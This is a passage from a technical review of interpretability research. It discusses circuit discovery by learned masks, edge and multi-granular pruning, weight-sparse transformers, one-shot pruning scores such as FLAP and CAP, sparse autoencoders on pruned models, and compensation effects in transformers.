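The derivative with respect to one mask value is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = \nabla_{h_i} L_{\text{task}} \cdot (a_i - r_i) + \lambda .$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate for this node, with the task loss as the output measure. Attribution patching computes this estimate once, in the intact model, while mask training recomputes it at every step in the current circuit, so that it accounts for earlier removals. Mask training can also restore a removed node if later removals make it useful, whereas ACDC never restores an edge it has removed.

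The finished mask has to be all zeros and ones. Gao and colleagues give each node a parameter $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1 and keep the node if $\tau_i$ is above zero. This yes-or-no rule is a step function, which is flat on both sides of the step, so its gradient is zero and training can't start. They get around this with a *surrogate gradient*. The forward pass uses the step, but the backward pass treats it as a sigmoid $\sigma$, which slopes upward everywhere:

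$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\;\sigma(\tau_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(\tau_i)\big).$$

Suppose $\tau_i$ is 0.2, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25, and the first term of $\partial L/\partial m_i$ is −0.00004. Adding $\lambda$ makes the derivative +0.00006, so gradient descent lowers $\tau_i$ a little at each step until it falls below zero and the node drops out. If the first term were −0.01, the derivative would be −0.0099 and $\tau_i$ would rise. The estimate is biased because switching a node off changes the loss in one jump, while the gradient measures only a local slope.

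Another solution is to make the mask random during training. The program draws each mask value from a distribution between −0.1 and 1.1, then moves anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many values are exactly 0 or 1. The chance that a value is above zero varies smoothly with the distribution's parameter, so gradient descent can reduce the expected size of the circuit directly. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this, but it didn't do better than the surrogate gradient.

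### Masks over edges

In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush used learned masks to find small subnetworks inside language models. The method, now called subnetwork probing, trains a mask over nodes using a smooth approximation of the step function. Gao and colleagues consider the circuits it finds in ordinary models too large to interpret. Conmy and colleagues found that subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC.

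*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the masks on the connections (edges) between components instead. Edge Pruning keeps the outputs that make up the residual stream separate, so that each component can receive the clean value of some and the corrupted value of others. The loss includes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, so the circuit is trained to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. A second term pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. With edge masks alone, training got stuck before it reached high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added node masks that can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

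They tested the method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit in the table leaves out about 96.6% of the edges. Choosing randomly between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
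| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The advantage was smaller on simpler tasks. With a single sentence template, or when the model only had to choose "he" or "she", all three methods found about equally faithful circuits until the circuits became very sparse. The poor result for edge attribution patching is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score for the same model and task on the MIB benchmark. The variety of templates may partly explain the discrepancy.

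Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". A circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% of them right, compared with 82% for the full model, and gave the same answer as the full model 90% of the time. When the prompt included three worked examples, the method found a circuit of 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first circuit. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

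Training from 12 random starting points on GPT-2 small gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but with different edges. For any two circuits, 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one were in both, which means that two circuits of equal size share about two-thirds to four-fifths of their edges. The method therefore returns one of several working circuits, as ACDC does.

Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each edge of a circuit, once from the full model and once from the circuit, and compared the damage. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. This is good evidence about the edges in the circuit, but they tested no others, so they couldn't have found anything the circuit left out. They warn that a circuit can misrepresent the model's computation even if its outputs match the model's perfectly.

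### Masks at several levels of detail

Edge masks treat each head and MLP as a single unit. Masking the connections between neurons would take far more memory, since one MLP in GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million of them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) masks nodes at several levels in one training run, from whole attention blocks and MLPs down to single neurons. Each level has its own size penalty, and removing a block removes everything inside it. The masks add only 55,465 parameters to GPT-2 small, and training takes 6 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning. The method doesn't identify which of the remaining nodes pass information to each other.

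On the indirect object task, the method kept 21 of the 144 heads, all 12 MLPs and 24,564 of the 36,864 neurons inside them. (Haider and colleagues' summary table lists 12,300 neurons as kept, but their layer-by-layer counts show that this is the number removed.) The circuit's logit difference was 3.20, almost the same as the model's 3.18. But its KL divergence was 0.60, compared with 0.36 for an Edge Pruning circuit of similar sparsity, so the circuit matched the model's preference between the names better than it matched the model's other predictions.

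Eleven of the surviving heads are in the first layer and the other ten are in the last three layers. The circuit therefore has no induction or S-inhibition heads, although Wang and colleagues gave both a central role and patching experiments have detected several of them. The replacement values may explain their absence. Haider and colleagues replace each removed part's activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. If that prompt has new names in the same order, the removed S-inhibition heads still signal the right position, and the name movers can use that signal.

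Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in their early experiments. In one task, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, so filling in values from the other prompt leaves the name in place, and the circuit doesn't have to include the part that copies it. These circuits scored well but were unsatisfying to look at, so Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation instead, averaging over the model's general training text.

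### Models trained with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also changed the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They wanted each neuron to have so few connections that a person could follow them. Unlike one-shot pruning, this method shapes the model during training. The resulting model takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than an ordinary model of the same ability.

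They then used learned masks to find circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each circuit's nodes are very small units, such as one neuron, one number in a head's query, or one position in the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

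Gao and colleagues took two steps that help their circuits score well. They ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find the best settings, and they rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to reduce the loss. They say it's unclear whether this adjustment to the logits is justified in general.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on this circuit, part of it removing leftover nodes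 by hand.

They also tested whether the pruned circuits were necessary. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. This shows that the model uses those nodes, but a node could pass the test and still have a different function in the circuit than in the full model.

Another task, closing nested lists, provides better evidence. In the proposed circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the size of that average indicates the nesting depth. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The intact model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Because this test used the whole model, the choice of ablation couldn't have produced the result.

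Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass causal scrubbing and that inserting random values from the training text is a much harder test than mean ablation. They argue that this matters little because unnatural activations should hurt a circuit far more often than they help it. That would be reasonable for arbitrary ablations, but mask training tries many combinations of ablations and keeps the ones that help.

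### A replication with a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by Jacob Drori that followed Gao and colleagues' paper, tested what such a search can produce. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks, such as continuing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". The paper's main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, mostly held up. It held for all three sparse models on two tasks and for two of them on the third.

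Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Training on stories should not teach a model this rule. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the required word a probability of about 95%, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

A mask can do this because choosing it is a kind of training. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to keep 30. Drori cites earlier studies in which masks alone produced good results on vision tasks in networks with random weights. One commenter compared this to finding a usable screw by searching through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal. Finding one that way wouldn't prove that the shape of a real screw tells us nothing about its purpose. The gap between 10 and 30 nodes suggests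 that the real task had more support in the model. But low loss in a small circuit isn't enough to show that the model contained that circuit, so researchers can compare its size with that of a circuit found for a nonsense task.

Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the model. When the intact model predicts the pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit keeps this head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are large on names and nearly zero elsewhere. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

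Pruning also changed how individual nodes behaved. One was positive for male names in the intact model and negative for female names in the pruned model. Another indicated whether a sentence was a question, but only after pruning. This matters because Drori, like most people who interpret circuits, described the nodes from their activations in the pruned model.

The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned on sentences whose two names have opposite genders, and two rules fit all of them. The right rule is to match the pronoun to the first name's gender, and the wrong one is to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names are male, the wrong rule gives "her". The intact model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the wrong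 rule alone. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

### How layer normalization helps small circuits

Before the model computes its final logits, layer normalization divides the residual stream by its own size. Suppose that in the intact model, ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole vector has length 10. After division, their total contribution is $5/10 = 0.5$. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and removes so much else that the vector's length falls to 1, the the remaining node's contribution is $0.5/1 = 0.5$, so it appears to contribute as much as all ten did. Dividing by the original length would give only 0.05.

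Drori confirmed that the residual stream was smaller after pruning. To block the effect, Drori saved the divisors from the intact model and used them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The new circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in a model with a residual stream 3,072 numbers wide, but worse in a model 1,024 wide. The worse result surprised Drori and may have been due to an unlucky choice of pruning settings. Fixing the divisors blocks this one effect, but the circuits can still be wrong.

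Drori's choice of ablation may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues replaced removed activations with their means, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Zeroing usually shrinks the residual stream more than mean ablation does, so layer normalization then scales it up more. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. The replication therefore shows that this kind of pruning can go badly wrong, but not how often it did in Gao and colleagues' models.

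### Random and adversarial ablation

Another commenter, who works on splitting a model's weights into simple parts, had seen similar failures. In a large enough model, removing nodes that used to cancel others can produce almost any output.

Suppose three nodes, K, X and Y, add 1, 3 and −3 to the logit difference. In the full model, X and Y cancel, so the total is 1. A mask that keeps only X gives a total of 3, which looks excellent for a one-node circuit, but only because the mask removed Y.

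As a remedy, the commenter proposes ablating subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. After the first mask is used to select the circuit, the experimenter ablates random subsets of the remaining nodes, or trains a second mask to find the subset whose removal does the most harm. If the circuit is X alone, the second mask can leave Y running and ablate K, which brings the total to 0. K alone also fails, because ablating X and leaving Y gives −2. The smallest circuit that always reaches the full model's 1 is K and X together. This stricter test tends to require larger circuits. It can be too strict, since a second mask tailored to each prompt could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group applies the same ablations to a whole batch of prompts. They say this method also removes the need to fix the divisors in layer normalization.

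In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues build adversarial ablation into training. They divide the weights of a small language model into components and require the model to preserve its outputs even when an adversary chooses the most harmful way to remove the components that supposedly don't matter for a given input. They object that other methods often ablate at random, or look for the largest set of nodes they can remove without changing the output.

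Drori criticizes the pruning step and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. But they leave the comparison of circuit sizes open, because Gao and colleagues used the same kind of pruning on both the sparse and the ordinary models. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that gives more faithful circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tries to explain single weights across all of the training data, so its explanations don't depend on a mask chosen for one task.

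Drori also wanted similar checks on *attribution graphs*, which trace a model's answer through a simpler replacement for some of its layers. Drori expected these graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, one such replacement could misrepresent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs.

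## Whether one-shot pruning scores pick out causally important components

Training a mask takes many steps for each task. A one-shot score needs only a few forward passes, so it would save a lot of work if the components it ranked highest were the ones that patching finds. In small models, pruning scores find task-relevant heads much more often than chance, but they also keep many heads that the task doesn't need and drop a few that it does need.

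SparseGPT and Wanda score individual weights, while patching usually tests whole heads. The closest available comparison uses FLAP, a one-shot method that scores whole heads.

### What FLAP keeps

FLAP (Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning) scores each attention head by combining the size of its weights with statistics of its activations, and removes the lowest-scoring heads. It normally also adds a correction to each layer to offset the damage from removing them. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, left out the correction because they only wanted to know which heads FLAP would choose.

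One study tested FLAP on GPT-2 small with five tasks, including indirect object identification and predicting years. It used an automated form of path patching to find a reference circuit for each task. It then looked for the smallest set of heads FLAP could keep that performed as well as this circuit, with every other head set to its activations on the corrupted prompt. On average, FLAP removed 45% of the model's heads and kept about 87% of the heads in the reference circuits.

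That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because a random 55% of the heads would contain about 55% of the reference heads. FLAP's sets were also much larger than necessary. On the pronoun task, path patching found a circuit of 5 heads, while FLAP had to keep 87 to do about as well.

### Scoring the difference between two prompts

A head can be very active on a task's prompts for reasons unrelated to the task. Andersen and colleagues therefore proposed a *contrastive* score, which uses the change in a head's activations between the clean and corrupted prompts:

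$$\tilde S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \big\|X_j^{\text{clean}} - X_j^{\text{corrupted}}\big\|_2 .$$

The contrastive formula is Wanda's formula with the input replaced by the difference between its values on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose two inputs each have a weight of 1. The first is 5 on both prompts, and the second is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Wanda's formula gives them scores of 5 and 2, while the contrastive formula gives them 0 and 2, so the ranking reverses.

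The new score is higher for heads that respond to the pattern the task depends on. An induction head, for example, attends strongly to a particular token only when an earlier token is repeated. If the corrupted prompt has no repetition, the head behaves differently and gets a high score. With contrastive scores, Andersen and colleagues could remove 68% of the heads on average while keeping about 86% of the reference heads, compared with 32% for a random choice. On the pronoun task, the set shrank from 87 heads to 38 and included all 5 in the reference circuit.

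Those results come from sets matched to the reference circuit's performance. For the next table, pruning instead stops just before performance drops sharply. Each percentage is the share of the model's logit difference that a set restores.

| Task | Path patching | FLAP | Contrastive FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 heads, 97% | 49 heads, 94% (17 of the 21) | 22 heads, 67% (16 of the 21) |
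| Years | 8 heads, 80% | 16 heads, 8% (3 of the 8) | 31 heads, 69% (7 of the 8) |
| Pronouns | 5 heads, 75% | 35 heads, 33% (3 of the 5) | 29 heads, 32% (4 of the 5) |
| Repeated names | 22 heads, 93% | 9 heads, 49% (3 of the 22) | 45 heads, 89% (20 of the 22) |
| Docstring | 46 heads, 65% | 23 heads, 36% (overlap unclear) | 52 heads, 69% (33 of the 46) |

(The overlap published for FLAP on the docstring task doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads.)

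On the indirect object task, the contrastive set of 22 heads contains 16 of the reference heads, while a random set of that size would contain about 3. Yet it restores much less of the behaviour than path patching does with 21 heads. The gap is clearer on the pronoun task, where the contrastive set contains four of the five reference heads and 25 others but restores less than half as much as the five heads do. A set can therefore overlap heavily with the reference heads and still perform poorly, because a single missing head can be the most important one.

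Contrastive scores can miss heads that behave the same way on every prompt. A previous token head always attends to the token before the current one. Its attention pattern is therefore the same on the two contrasted prompts, and its output changes only where the words it copies change. The indirect object circuit still depends on such heads, so Andersen and colleagues merge the contrastive set with the ordinary one. On the pronoun task, the merged set has 48 heads, includes all five from the reference circuit, and restores 69%.

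The score also doesn't account for how later layers use a change in a head's output. Attribution patching accounts for this with a gradient, but contrastive FLAP multiplies the change only by the size of a weight. A head whose output changes greatly therefore gets a high score even if nothing downstream uses the change. This may explain why the contrastive sets contain so many extra heads.

It is somewhat unclear which score produced these results. The formula above takes the size of the difference between activations, but Andersen and colleagues' pseudocode computes a score for each prompt and then subtracts one from the other. The two methods can give different results. For example, an input might have values of 3 and 4 at two tokens of the clean prompt, and 4 and 3 at the same tokens of the corrupted prompt. Its size is 5 on both prompts, so the pseudocode gives it a score of 0, while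 the formula gives it a score of about 1.4 times the weight.

### Path patching is an imperfect reference

The comparison depends on path patching having found the right heads, but the heads it finds vary greatly with its settings. Andersen and colleagues included a head if its effect was enough standard deviations from the average, provided that at least one effect exceeded a fixed minimum. They tried 16 combinations of these thresholds. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 13 to 115 heads and restored 27% to 114% of the logit difference. The reference was the smallest circuit that restored at least 75%, or the best compromise if none did.

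A circuit found by hand for the same task had 15 heads, 14 of which were also in the automated circuit. For the docstring task, the reference circuit had 46 heads in one of Andersen and colleagues' comparisons and 36 in another. The contrastive set lacked 13 of the 46 reference heads and still did slightly better than the reference, so more than one set of heads works.

Path patching can also miss components that have a working backup, so a pruning method that kept one of them would seem mistaken. The reference circuits contain no MLPs because Andersen and colleagues patched only attention heads. If a pruning method and path patching both pick out a head, that is good evidence that the head matters, but settling a disagreement between them requires a direct test.

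### Pruning with measured effects

Another approach is to measure each head's effect first and use the result to prune. Causal Attribution Pruning, or CAP, does this. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the model's loss rose on a set of reasoning problems:

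$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f^{\text{mask}(h)}(x),\,y) - L(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

CAP rescales these effects to run from 1 to 10, then scores each weight in a head by multiplying the weight's size by the head's rescaled effect. A weight of 0.1 in the most important head therefore gets the same score as a weight of 1.0 in the least important one. CAP has no measurements for MLPs, so it multiplies their weights by the average rescaled effect of the heads in the same layer. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model.

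Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multi-step yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unpruned | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.37 |
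| 10% | CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.44 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.70 |
| 20% | CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.57 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50% | CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

CAP scores higher than Wanda in five of the six comparisons at 10% and 20% sparsity, with a very large gap on ARC-Challenge at 20%. The exception is GSM8K at 20%, where CAP scores 65.4% and Wanda 72.1%. But the results look too noisy to read much into any one of them. Wanda's GSM8K score rises by more than 12 points when sparsity increases from 10% to 20%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, both methods score higher on ARC-Challenge at 50% sparsity than at 10%.

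Answer formatting probably explains some of this. Sheth and colleagues counted only answers written in a required form on the last line. CAP scored 6.9% on yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of those answers must have been missing or unreadable. A method could therefore gain or lose many points depending on whether the model still followed the format, even if its reasoning changed little.

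Sheth and colleagues also didn't test CAP with every head's causal score set to 1, which would reduce it to magnitude pruning over the whole model and show how much the causal scores contribute. CAP differs from Wanda in both how it scores weights and how it compares them, so either could explain the gains. CAP tended to do worse on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge when Sheth and colleagues measured the causal effects on Wikipedia text. This is the best hint that the measured effects help, but they give no figures for it.

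CAP also tests heads one at a time, so it may remove most of two heads that back each other up.

### When all the heads survive and the answer is wrong

Keeping the right heads isn't enough if pruning damages their inputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 small by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by weight size or at random. They tested each version on 300 sentences from the indirect object task, where the original model was correct 94.8% of the time.

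The worst result came from removing 30% of the neurons by weight size. All 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit remained, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. The logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48. The name movers still copied names, but head 9.6 now had an attention weight of 0.65 on the subject and 0.05 on the indirect object. The name movers' direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.58 to −1.10. Removing the neurons had apparently corrupted the information these heads use to direct their attention.

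Removing heads by weight size caused a different failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka scored each head by the size of its query weights, and the lowest-scoring 30% included 10 of the 26 circuit heads. A random choice would include about 8, so this score was, if anything, slightly worse than chance at protecting the circuit. With 50% of heads removed, the name movers contributed nothing and accuracy was 45.7%. Yet these models had the lowest perplexity of the four kinds at every sparsity level.

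| Model | Accuracy on the indirect object task | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, smallest weights | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 30% of neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| 30% of heads, random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

Perplexity ranks the model with 17.7% accuracy ahead of two models that do twice as well on the task. That accuracy is the lowest of all 12 models, so anyone who tested the task would notice the damage. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's claim that accuracy also hides the damage therefore doesn't fit their own results. The model's perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the original, so it would not pass an ordinary perplexity check either. These results show that perplexity can be misleading when used to choose *between* damaged models.

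The study provides little evidence about the pruning methods most people use. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test SparseGPT or Wanda, and they deleted whole heads and neurons without adjusting the remaining weights. They used a single random seed, so each random result comes from one draw and could be unusual. They also describe the neuron score inconsistently. In the methods section, they write that they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but when they explain the 17.7% result, they say that pruning removed those with the largest. If they removed the neurons with the largest weights, the result shows only that deleting high-scoring neurons does harm, which is what the score predicts.

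A method that scores only heads would miss most of what the model uses for the year-prediction task, which relies mainly on MLPs. In the test on this task, removing 30% of the neurons by weight size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%.

### A score depends on what it is meant to preserve

A head that is dispensable for one task can matter for another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained on-off switches for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL to find heads they could remove without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They removed 729 heads, and perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. But the number of training passages the model could recite from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473. When they chose heads using LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, they found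 a different set of dispensable heads.

This doesn't mean that the 729 heads specialise in memorisation. Removing the same number at random cut recitation even further, to 330 passages, though it also ruined the model's perplexity. Exact recitation seems to be fragile, like the short tasks that Wang and Bagci found were among the first to fail under any kind of damage. But the result does show that "redundant" needs a task attached to it. (The method trains a mask, so it isn't a one-shot score, but the same applies to both.)

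How well a score predicts the importance of a whole layer also depends on the model. Many researchers judge a layer by the cosine similarity between its input and its output, assuming that a layer that barely changes the vector's direction contributes little. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared this measure with the accuracy lost when they removed each layer. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). In OLMo, layer 16 looked unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

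Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can have a cosine score arbitrarily close to zero and still be essential to every answer, because later layers can amplify a small change. This is a problem for any score computed only from a layer's own output, including the reconstruction error that SparseGPT minimises. Measured importance also varied by task, whereas cosine similarity ranked the layers in nearly the same order for every dataset. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one.

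Even with the task fixed, which score does better can depend on how damage is measured. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, studied heads that put most of their attention on the marker at the start of every text, which carries no information about the text. They ablated heads one at a time and found that removing those with the most attention on this marker almost never affected accuracy on a broad knowledge test. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared pruning by this attention score with a version of Wanda that removes whole components. At 25% pruning, Wanda gave much better perplexity (10.75 against 20.55), but pruning by attention score gave higher average accuracy over eight benchmarks (63.1% against 57.2%).

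A high attention score in a late layer is good evidence that the model can do without the head. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model needs it, because removing low-scoring heads sometimes hurt the model and sometimes had no effect. Llama also needed some high-scoring heads in its early layers.

A component's importance can also change during pruning. In the year-prediction task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that patching head 9.1 had a larger effect after they pruned other heads, possibly because it had taken over some of their function, as backup name movers do. A ranking made in the intact model may therefore become inaccurate as pruning proceeds, and one made in a pruned model may not apply to the original.

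### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Researchers who want finer units than heads often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from a large set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word. The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds the activation from the active ones:

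$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training one takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether an autoencoder trained on the original model still works after pruning. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) treats pruning as a change $\varepsilon$ to the activations that the autoencoder reads. For standard designs there is a constant $L$ such that

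$$\|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|\varepsilon\| .$$

The less a pruning method changes the activations, the lower the upper limit on how much the autoencoder's output can change. This is a reason to expect Wanda, which takes the inputs into account, to do better than magnitude pruning. But if $L$ is large, a small change in the activations could still have a large effect on the output. Even a small change in the total output could switch a particular feature off.

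The experiments mostly agree with this for moderate pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half of the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models did only slightly worse on the pruned models than autoencoders trained from scratch on the pruned models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also found that existing autoencoders remained usable after Wanda pruning at up to 50% sparsity, across three model families. Wanda preserved features up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning.

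The same study tested whether the features that survive pruning are the ones that matter, and found that they are not. Ablating robust features had nearly the same effect as ablating fragile ones, with a difference below 1.2% in every condition. How often a feature was active did predict survival, and rare features survived much better than common ones. Surviving pruning is therefore a poor indicator of causal importance.

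An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also be misleading. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's model with 17.7% accuracy, the relative error in layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 156, a clear sign of damage. But after they removed 70% of the neurons at random, the error in layer 6 was 0.65, lower than the original model's 0.80, even though perplexity had risen from 11.5 to 1,126. Before using an autoencoder trained before pruning on a pruned model, researchers should check that it preserves the model's predictions and that the same features are active on the same text.

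### Narrowing the search, then patching

The most reasonable use of a pruning score is to decide what to patch first. Andersen and colleagues do this in Accelerated Path Patching (APP). They run path patching only on the heads kept by ordinary FLAP, contrastive FLAP or both, which rules out at least 56% of the heads. This cut the computation by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits restored 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76% for a full search.

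Patching can't recover a head that the score has already excluded. On the indirect object task, the merged set contained 90% of the reference heads in GPT-2 small but only 53% in GPT-2 large. Averaged over the five tasks, the final APP circuits contained 78% of the reference heads in GPT-2 small and between 54% and 66% in the three larger models, where a full search takes the most compute.

Attribution patching can also narrow the search, but Andersen and colleagues didn't compare their scores with it. Until someone does, attribution patching seems the better default because it estimates a component's effect on the answer. Contrastive scores could supply additional candidates.

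It is best to patch candidate components in the original model with all its heads active, however the candidates were chosen, because pruning can change how much a component matters. Pruning scores need the same rechecks as gradient estimates, including exact patches on a random sample of the excluded components. If several of those components matter, the score has excluded too many and the search needs a larger set.

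## Why a circuit that passes the tests may still not be the mechanism

A circuit can be faithful, beat random circuits and work on new prompts, and still misdescribe how the model produces its answer. These tests all compare outputs after an intervention on the model, and different computations can produce the same outputs under the same interventions. Researchers have found four problems with relying on these tests. Later components can compensate for a removed one, several circuits can pass the same tests, a patch can work through a pathway that normally does nothing, and the place where patching works best can be a poor predictor of where editing works best.

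### Later components that make up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by comparing each layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their normal outputs. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and lets later layers respond.

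On 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", the total effect of removing an attention layer was usually smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Two processes explain the gap. Sometimes a later attention layer adds more to the answer's logit after the removal. In other cases, a later MLP that had been pushing the logit down pushes it down less. McGrath and colleagues call the second process *erasure*. Here is an invented example of each.

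| Case | Head adds | Later component adds | Sum | Later component after ablation | Sum after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and its total effect is 0.3. In the backup case, 0.3 understates the head's contribution, because the head supplied the whole signal in the intact model. In the erasure case, 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, because the later MLP was already cancelling the rest. A gap between the direct and total effects therefore doesn't prove that a backup exists. Telling the two cases apart also requires looking at what the later components do in the intact model.

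In the middle layers of Chinchilla, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of this after ablations in early layers, and MLPs did nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later layers responded. (This 92% measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it repaired.)

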